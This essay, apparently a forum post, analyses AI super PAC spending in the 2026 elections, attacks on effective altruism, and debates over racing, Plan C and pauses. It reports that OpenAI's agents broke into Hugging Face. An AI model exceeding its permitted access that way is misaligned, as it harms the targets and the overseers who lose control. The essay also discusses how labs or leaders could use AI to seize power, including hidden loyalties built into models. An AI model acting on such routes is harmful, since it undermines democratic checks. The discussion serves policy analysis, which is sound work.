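Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It supports light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws and could undo SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife are among its largest donors. The network and its affiliates said in April 2026 that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

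Public First, a rival network, appeared a few months later to counter it. Anthropic (2026) says it gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of that network, half in February and half in July, on the condition that the money not be used to influence any election. This condition limits campaign spending less than it seems to, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for educational work and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei also gave the network $1 million himself.

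Anthropic's staff gave smaller sums directly to candidates. The Transformer article *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found 302 donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026. At the reported average of about $12,500 per donor, they came from around 70 people. Bores received $186,000 and Wiener, who was running for Congress, more than $110,000. Employees of Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research and 80,000 Hours gave to the same two candidates. Transformer thinks the movement's influence may partly explain the pattern.

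The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran in the Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry therefore beat the candidate it had targeted without electing an opponent of regulation, and Public First spent on a losing candidate a sum equal to about a third of what all the "pro-safety" super PACs spent during the whole election cycle.

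Trackers put total spending by AI super PACs at between $72 million and $79 million. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives the lower figure, of which "pro-innovation" groups spent $27.9 million and "pro-safety" groups $44.4 million. The "pro-safety" label covers two quite different camps, as the table shows.

| Groups | Main backers | What they want | Record in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Light rules, set nationally | Lost all three competitive races it entered; won mostly in safe seats |
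| Public First | Anthropic, some of its staff, other donors | Binding safety rules for frontier labs | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To make AI industry money a liability for candidates | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

The results are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the ten defeated candidates were Republicans, who might have lost anyway. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office counted primary wins for 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed and for everyone Public First Action had supported except Bores. But a network that backs favourites will usually have a good record, whatever effect its spending has.

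The money may have mattered more through the fear it caused. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that he began giving because politicians might stay silent if a rich opponent was ready to punish them. He had watched the crypto industry do this in 2024. Leading the Future's threat had weakened by autumn 2026, partly because OpenAI's employees objected. Their revolt was part of the reason Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. The staff who had brought Altman back in 2023 could evidently restrain an executive whose actions they disliked.

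Guardrails Alliance and its allies come closest to campaigning against power concentration itself, because they believe the main problem with AI is who controls it. Effective altruists don't lead this camp, though some AI workers fund it. Some Democrats complained that the camp's opposition to members of their party might help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI.

### What the accusers can document

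David Sacks, Donald Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation in November 2025, when he said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces Sacks's figure of $1 billion to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps organisations that warn about AI. Weiss-Blatt attributes that sum to a few donors, above all Moskovitz, and describes the result as a top-down movement.

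She is right that the funding comes from a small circle, as effective altruists themselves say. But the $1 billion covers efforts to study the risks as well as to reduce them, so it is not a publicity budget. Sacks's evidence that the money changed public opinion was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for the poll to prove that donors caused the gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. The 2026 elections support him, since voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures and the main campaigners on that subject were populists of the left and right.

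Sacks had his own interests, as a venture capitalist who had long argued for light regulation, and the administration he served later quarreled with Anthropic. In September 2026, weeks after a court found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company, senior officials began attacking effective altruism by name (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes government publicity that cast the movement as the enemy. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports a parallel effort to make Dario Amodei the face of AI pessimism. These officials wanted Claude without Anthropic's conditions, which gives them at least as strong a motive as any donor they accuse.

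The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made a more specific charge in October. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) claims that there was a "premeditated" plan to win public support for a government-enforced slowdown. Wang's main evidence is *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that 1,300 frontier-lab employees signed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

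Wang shows that one of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, and that Encode has funders close to the movement. These links are public, and some are strong, but others are weak. Wang ties the other leader, Steven Adler, to the movement partly through a job at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, and a donation to a Public First super PAC. None of this evidence shows that anyone planned the campaign before the event that prompted it, and that event came from OpenAI, not the movement. People who have worried about rogue AI for years would naturally respond quickly when it appeared.

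Wang's claim that Anthropic is Public First's primary funder is probably wrong. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported at the end of June that the group had raised more than $80 million, of which $20 million came from Anthropic. Even after the July gift, Anthropic's share of the total was at most about 40%. Wang may only have meant that Anthropic was the largest donor, but outsiders can't check this because this kind of nonprofit doesn't have to publish its donors.

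Left-wing critics accuse the movement of serving rich technologists, whereas Sacks accused it of frightening the public. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in the New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified an oligarchy they wanted anyway. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) rejects Trump's complaint about pessimism and thinks the movement's real faults are worse. Neither magazine has an obvious financial stake in AI, though both have long opposed the political influence of billionaires. Donors' motives are hard to document, and a movement can serve an oligarch's interests without having been created to do so.

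A more testable version of this criticism is that the movement's favoured rules protect leading firms from competition. Some people on the left and supporters of Leading the Future both make this charge. It doesn't fit the state laws well, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act put most of their duties on the largest developers. It fits other parts of Anthropic's programme better. When Anthropic announced its July gift, it also asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips and action against "distillation", in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Both policies may be sensible for national security, and both would help Anthropic stay ahead. The same statement also said that governments should be able to block dangerous models, which could hurt the company. An independent campaigner could support all of these policies, but would probably be quicker to mention which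 ones help the company that is paying.

### Did the movement make its own enemies?

In a May 2026 essay about Anthropic's money, Rowe complained of "undemocratic political spending" but noted that opponents of AI safety were also spending more. In the argument that followed in the replies, Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, suggested that the AI safety community had created those opponents by focusing so hard on influence and power.

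Shah accepted that the opponents were acting in bad faith, but thought they must have had some reason for targeting effective altruists. The opponents had mostly left AI ethics researchers alone, and had fought SB 1047 furiously while barely discussing other bills that would have been much harder on small companies. Shah later regretted the word "undemocratic". He had nothing against gaining influence, which he does himself, but thought the movement was naive in how it went about it.

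Mike Levine replied that the opponents would say anything that helped them win. They had used money from Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, to attack Bores for being too close to Palantir. Levine argued that the industry had always contained people who disliked any responsibility and had a commercial interest in avoiding oversight. He said that AI safety advocates, by pursuing influence, "merely activated and organized" them, and that blaming the advocates for starting the conflict assumes that an unregulated industry is the natural order of things.

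Other participants offered reasons that don't involve misconduct. Tobias Häberli thought that policymakers had liked the movement's ideas better, which made it a bigger threat, and pointed out that SB 1047 had gone through an open democratic process. Another participant, Cullen, said that opponents will naturally go after a powerful, coordinated group. Shah answered that they were all presuming a conflict, when he was asking how it began.

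In the 2024 elections, the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, punished candidates who favoured regulation and rewarded friendly ones in both parties. Leading the Future copied the model and has some of the same investors. No group like the AI safety community had provoked Fairshake, so investors evidently need little provocation beyond the prospect of regulation. Leading the Future also predates Public First. Levine therefore seems right about why the industry spends money to oppose regulation.

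Shah has a better case on why the industry's allies made effective altruism their villain. The movement had placed fellows in government through a little-known institute, and its large campaign spending began well before 2025. In 2022 a super PAC funded by Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Oregon. In an unpublished post about the Flynn campaign, written at the time, Rowe feared that one bad news story could ruin the movement's reputation. Linch, another participant, took a similar position, arguing that the opponents would have existed anyway but that the movement's conduct had made it a good target. In 2026 the movement's allies spent even more on Bores, who also lost.

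The disagreement affects whether the movement should show restraint. If Levine were entirely right, restraint would gain the movement nothing. In Linch's view, restraint won't make the industry accept regulation, but it would deprive the industry's allies of true stories to tell about the movement.

### What the public thinks

Most of the people in this dispute are officials, journalists, donors and technology workers, and nearly all of them have heard of effective altruism. Most Americans probably had not heard of it when the dispute began. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, surveyed American adults in 2022 and estimated that between about 3% and 7% had heard of it, depending on how strictly it checked that they knew the term.

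The 2022 survey was taken before FTX collapsed and before the president's advisers began attacking the movement, so more people must know the name now, and the survey can't show what they have concluded since. But Scribner was still calling it an "obscure philosophy" in September 2026 and explaining to readers what it was. Many people may hear the administration's version first, and it is easier for enemies to define an organisation that has no public reputation.

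Concern about AI has spread without help from the movement's name. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The damage to the movement's reputation is therefore greatest among people who work on AI policy, and it affects access to officials more than votes. Ordinary voters are more likely to react to the money. Bores's opponents accused him of being beholden to billionaires because of Public First's support, a charge that voters could understand without knowing anything about effective altruism.

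### Is campaign money a different kind of power?

The movement's political work does reasonably well on the tests of fair methods and accountability that Claude's constitution sets for legitimate power. Lobbying and campaign donations are legal, and the movement's opponents use them too. New York's voters rejected a candidate despite $15 million spent on his behalf. Nobody in the 2026 elections lost the ability to refuse, as people do in a coup.

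The difference is less clear for gradual concentration. Anthropic's $40 million was less than 0.003% of its value when it listed, so it could give a hundred times as much at every election and its shareholders would hardly notice. Voters could resist AI money in 2026 because they already had strong opinions about data centres and jobs. They won't have strong opinions about who may inspect a lab's training records. Few voters cared about crypto in 2024, and Congress then gave the industry much of what it wanted. An effective altruist who fears this kind of concentration should want limits on such spending even when it supports the side they favour. Eric Neyman, who has sometimes steered people towards political donations, wrote in reply to Rowe that he was scared too.

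The movement does worst on the test of openness. Federal records name people who give directly to candidates or super PACs, so Transformer could count gifts from Anthropic's staff. Public First Action doesn't have to name the donors who supplied most of its money, and Leading the Future's affiliated nonprofit can also keep its donors secret. Marcus Abramovitch, in the same discussion, said that donors who insist on secrecy create problems for everyone else in the movement. People who had nothing to do with a gift have to answer for it.

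Publishing the donors' names would let voters see how much of Public First Action's money comes from people whose wealth depends on Anthropic, and whether a charge like Wang's is exaggerated or understated. It wouldn't reduce the sums or remove the donors' interests. Congressional offices could similarly list who pays each fellow and which companies the funder holds shares in, and keep fellows off bills that affect those companies. Opponents would certainly use the lists in attack advertisements, but they already run such advertisements, and at present they can fill in the missing names themselves.

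## Whether the movement's ideas oppose concentrated power

Someone with no Anthropic shares, no friends at a lab and no need for a grant could still want a few people to control advanced AI because they trust those people to use it well. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill said that many people who worry about existential risk (extinction or some equally permanent disaster) favour "actually quite intense concentration of power". He disagrees with them but doesn't think their view is insane.

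### Why people who fear AI might want fewer labs

According to the economist Robin Hanson, many effective altruists think that a few careful AI developers would be safer than many, and easier to watch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every lab able to build the most dangerous systems has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. With twenty such labs, the chance that at least one does so is about 33%. With three it is about 6%, and lower still if those three are unusually careful.

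People who fear AI also want careful labs to have a lead, because a lab that is six months ahead of reckless rivals can spend that time on safety without falling behind.

Cynics suspect that this reasoning is a cover for keeping competitors out. Scott Alexander, whose blog is popular with effective altruists, gives two good pieces of evidence against this in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad. He also notes that the heads of the labs gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect, so they are probably sincere, though they could still want too much power.

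The arithmetic about twenty labs also counts only accidents, not the chance that one of the three remaining labs uses its AI to rule. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects every army to come to depend on AI for protection against other armies' AI, which would give a company that pulled far ahead unprecedented power even if its systems obeyed perfectly. In June 2026 she thought Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a few months of one another. To gain more time for safety, a careful lab would therefore have to build the kind of lead that worries her.

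### Plan C

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, a post on LessWrong dated 31 October, defends a detailed plan for using such a lead. He sorts the proposals of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, into two kinds. Plan A is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades, while researchers learn how to make AI safe. Plan C is for a world in which nobody achieves that and the race continues:

1. Labs that take safety seriously get as far ahead of the others as they can.
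2. When their AI is on the brink of superintelligence, they agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts.
3. They spend the pause on safety research, helped by the very advanced systems they have just built.
4. They release a superintelligence that they hope is safe, just before a reckless rival catches up.

Alexander calls this a dangerous plan with many subtle points to get right, but can't think of a better one if the race goes on. He dislikes a competing view he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). According to this view, careful companies must stop even if their rivals won't, their employees should quit, even those who work on safety, and careful countries should restrict AI whatever other countries do. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic fits this view.

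Alexander's main argument is that a global pause, his first choice, will probably fail, so a large share of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C. That plan needs careful labs with strong safety teams and a long lead. If a lab's safety staff quit, its pause will achieve less, and if the lab itself stops, the lead passes to a company that may not pause. He says that people in the movement took this for granted until about 2023, when public alarm over ChatGPT made a global pause seem more achievable. He complains that newer members have either never heard of Plan C or think it is a trick to speed up AI.

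Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, reconstructs the rest of Alexander's case to criticise it. On his reading, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who accepts some combination of four claims: nobody could make AI safe under Plan C, racing is wrong whatever its results, racing uses up valuable time, and resignations help bring about a pause. He also reads Alexander as thinking that SURA makes a global pause less likely.

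Mowshowitz accepts that many of the good outcomes would come through Plan C. But he argues that most of the disputed actions, such as public resignations, help both plans, and that moderate versions of SURA are probably good even for Plan C. He also argues that there would still be a case for stopping if all four claims were false.

### Buterin's objection

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects to the trust Plan C places in the people carrying it out. Buterin, the Ethereum co-creator whose gift supplied most of the Future of Life Institute's money, compares the plan with an American entrepreneur's openly nationalistic call to speed up. He finds Alexander's version far more thoughtful in tone but the same in practice, because both reason that AI is dangerous, that they are the good guys, and that they should therefore build it first.

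Buterin argues from Alexander's own earlier essays, which praised "asymmetric weapons", methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Logical debate is one, since it is easier to prove a true claim than a false one, whereas violence helps both sides equally. Buterin thinks Plan C fails this test. He also thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. If every group that trusts itself raced for superintelligence, the result would be the world that everybody in this debate fears. He thinks the underlying problem is that AI thinkers around San Francisco have come to identify with a small coalition instead of a large one.

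In Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander answers that he has always wanted a bargain that includes everybody, and that he objects only to demanding that the better side surrender once bargaining has failed. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army or a good country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

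Pace replies with a story about Mexico in which drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government. Some citizens raise a militia to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. He asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest it too.

The two sets of analogies differ over whether the better side creates a new danger by joining in. Alexander's are at least arguable for the risk of accidents, since the reckless labs would be racing anyway. Pace's fit the risk of concentrated power much better. The Democrats have to face voters again after they win, but the winner of a race to superintelligence might never have to, and it would be up to the militia whether to keep its promise to hand back power.

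Irving (2026), a safety researcher, thinks Alexander criticizes too weak a version of the unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, he proposes that one lab publicly stop its frontier training on terms it sets itself, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume if nobody follows. He adds that getting a company to promise to pause only when others do isn't clearly easier, because its managers would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals intend.

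| Proposal | What careful labs do | If rivals carry on | Who would have the strongest AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global pause (Plan A) | Stop along with everyone else | Governments have to enforce the pause | Nobody goes beyond the limit, but the enforcers gain power |
| Plan C | Race, then pause at the brink | Release just before rivals catch up | The careful labs, perhaps only one |
| SURA | Stop now, and staff resign | No plan, by Alexander's definition | Whichever lab kept going |
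| Irving's conditional pause | Stop publicly and invite others to join | Resume | Unclear, since the lab has spent part of its lead |

A limited version of Irving's idea has already happened. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company survived. But it was reacting to an embarrassing accident, and it isn't clear that a lab would pause over a danger only its own staff could see.

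The people around the movement are divided. Alexander describes a consensus for SURA among effective altruists and the "rationalists", the overlapping community that uses LessWrong, but readers there gave his post 515 points and Irving's reply 438. The scores suggest that neither side is a fringe, though they reflect only the people who voted and can't show what most effective altruists think.

### Whom the finished system would obey

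Alexander wrote Plan C to prevent AI from escaping human control, but his definition doesn't specify which humans would control it. On the brink of superintelligence, one or a few companies would have systems nobody else had and would be using them for research outsiders couldn't follow. Forethought's paper on coups describes how a lab's chief executive could use nearly the same conditions to build a hidden loyalty into its AI.

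Anthropic's current policy already resembles part of Plan C, since the company has limited its original promise to pause to cases where it is well ahead. A supporter of the plan could reduce the danger by insisting that outside examiners be present throughout, that several people approve every change to the model, and that the lab publish the system's intended values before the pause begins. These safeguards would use up little of the lead, and without them Plan C depends on the labs' good character. Konwinski (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, writing that "good intentions are not a governance system." The company had altered a model's behaviour without telling users and reversed the change after researchers objected. Konwinski was troubled that it had assumed the decision was its own to make.

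A well-meaning lab might also lose control of what it built. In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post for Forethought's newsletter, an author using the name nonplus estimates a roughly 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people will gain control of the future, assuming somebody builds superintelligence by 2100 and it reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and the two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes through a company's leader come to only about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government.

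Racing could therefore make one of the two most likely routes to concentrated power harder and the other easier, since a lab that keeps a democracy ahead of an autocracy also becomes a more useful partner for that democracy's leader. The figures are mostly one person's guesses, and the author says the ranges are wide. By these estimates, most of the blame falls on governments, which is convenient for a movement with friends at the labs, though the reasoning about governments' power over companies seems sound.

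The philosopher Leonard Dung and a co-author also dispute the case for racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, they argue that people who think it is in powerful nations' interest to race underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives.

### Utilitarians and blissful AIs

People who favour Plan C at least want careful humans to win. The utilitarians at AI companies whom Hendrycks warned about in September 2026 might not want that. Williams's proposal that humanists take the lead rests partly on the same fear.

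Utilitarian ethics can lead to the reasoning Hendrycks attacks. If only total wellbeing matters, and AI systems could feel far more of it than people, then replacing people might count as an improvement. But a utilitarian would need to be confident that the machines felt anything, and a mistake about that could not be undone if humans went extinct. Most versions of utilitarianism therefore give strong reasons for caution, at least until somebody can tell whether a machine is conscious.

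MacAskill rejects the conclusion more directly in a theory he has been working on, the "saturation view". On this view, further copies of the same kind of life add less and less value, so the best future would contain a great variety of lives rather than endless repetitions of the happiest one. One philosopher's theory can't show what lab staff believe, however, and there seems to be no survey of how many would accept human extinction in exchange for blissful AIs. Carlsmith, who helped to write Claude's constitution, has said that no private company should be in a position to risk humanity's future, which counts against applying the charge to everyone with such a background.

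Where the believers work may matter more than how many there are. MacAskill points out that a handful of people inside AI companies decide the character of systems that millions of people consult. Two or three believers in that group could do more harm than a thousand elsewhere. Hendrycks's fear is therefore a good argument for outside control of those decisions, regardless of what most effective altruists think.

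### The movement's case against a single ruler

MacAskill's reasons for wanting power widely spread are mostly about the long-term future. He thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, even after careful thought. He adds that people who reach the top of authoritarian states, such as Stalin, Hitler and Mao, tend to have worse values than most. Once in power, they are also less likely to improve, because people usually revise their values by arguing with equals, and a dictator has none.

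He has also argued that people with different values can gain a great deal by bargaining, since each can give up what matters little to them for what matters more. A dictator with mistaken values would have nobody left to bargain with. He would prefer society to reach "viatopia", his term for a condition in which it can keep steering itself. His model is the American Constitutional Convention, which in his view locked in a way of making decisions instead of a particular outcome.

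Forethought has tested these convictions by working out the best design for an international project to build superintelligence. Some people called the idea dystopian, and MacAskill admitted to Wiblin that there was a "huge tension" between it and Forethought's warnings about power grabs. He defends it because he thinks the likely alternative is a project run by the United States alone. He argues that any one democracy might become authoritarian, but five are unlikely to all do so, and each would want rules that forbid the AI from helping a coup in another.

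If each of five countries had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five did would be about 0.03%, but the chance that at least one did would be about 67%. So the rules would have to work with a dictator among the members, and that would be hardest if the dictator governed the country where the computers were.

### Would an AI-enabled dictator be worse than an average person?

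MacAskill has said elsewhere that the struggle for absolute power favours manipulative and sadistic people. A participant in an online discussion with him doubted that this would hold for someone who took over with AI. The participant thought such a person might need less political scheming and less desire to dominate others, and more technical foresight and understanding of the stakes. The participant also had a low opinion of the average person's values, and saw no clear reason to expect the dictator's to be worse.

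The sceptic also thought that public argument might be lost anyway. If AI systems become more persuasive than people, human debate could stop producing moral progress even where power is widely shared. A wise ruler could set up new ways to examine moral questions with AI's help, while competition between many powers might prevent those powers from doing so.

These are serious points, and nobody has data on AI-enabled dictators. But the filter would probably remain even if seizing power no longer required scheming, because anyone who takes control of billions of people without their consent has shown a willingness to do so, whatever tools they used. A ruler who started out average would also lose the people who could tell them they were wrong. Comparing a dictator with an average person seems mistaken anyway, because the alternative to a dictator is many people who can correct one another,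 however mediocre each of them is.

The sceptic imagines a ruler who is technically gifted, far-sighted and aware of enormous stakes. Many effective altruists would describe the lab leaders they admire in similar terms, which makes the argument more dangerous in this movement than in most others.

### Can consequences alone justify sharing power?

Nearly all of these reasons concern results, and a lab leader might think they don't apply to her. Suppose a future under shared power is worth 50 out of 100, while one under her control is worth 70 if her values are as good as she thinks and 10 if they aren't. She should refuse control unless she is more than two-thirds sure that her values are that good. Many past dictators were certain they were right, so her own certainty is poor evidence of this, and she has a good reason to refuse even if only consequences matter.

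But if she believes that a reckless rival is about to win, and that this would be worth only 20, she now needs to be just over one-sixth sure of herself. Her low opinion of her competitors has left her commitment to fair process very weak, and she has more motive than anyone to think badly of them. A race would make many lab leaders reason like this at once.

On Blunt's republican view, having a reckless rival doesn't make her takeover acceptable, because even a kind ruler shouldn't have unchecked power. She might therefore have to let a disaster happen, which Alexander would call surrender. Mowshowitz shows that someone can find such a rule compelling without adopting a whole moral theory. He says he doesn't believe in duties that hold regardless of results, yet he thinks it is evil to build something that might kill everyone.

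Consequentialist reasoning can justify a firm rule if people adopt the rule before they know who will be ahead and give someone else the power to enforce it. Anthropic has a firm rule that Claude must never help with extreme power grabs, but it binds the model, not the company's executives. Supporters of Plan C could now propose a rule for executives that names the outsiders who would decide, once the pause began, whom the finished system should serve.
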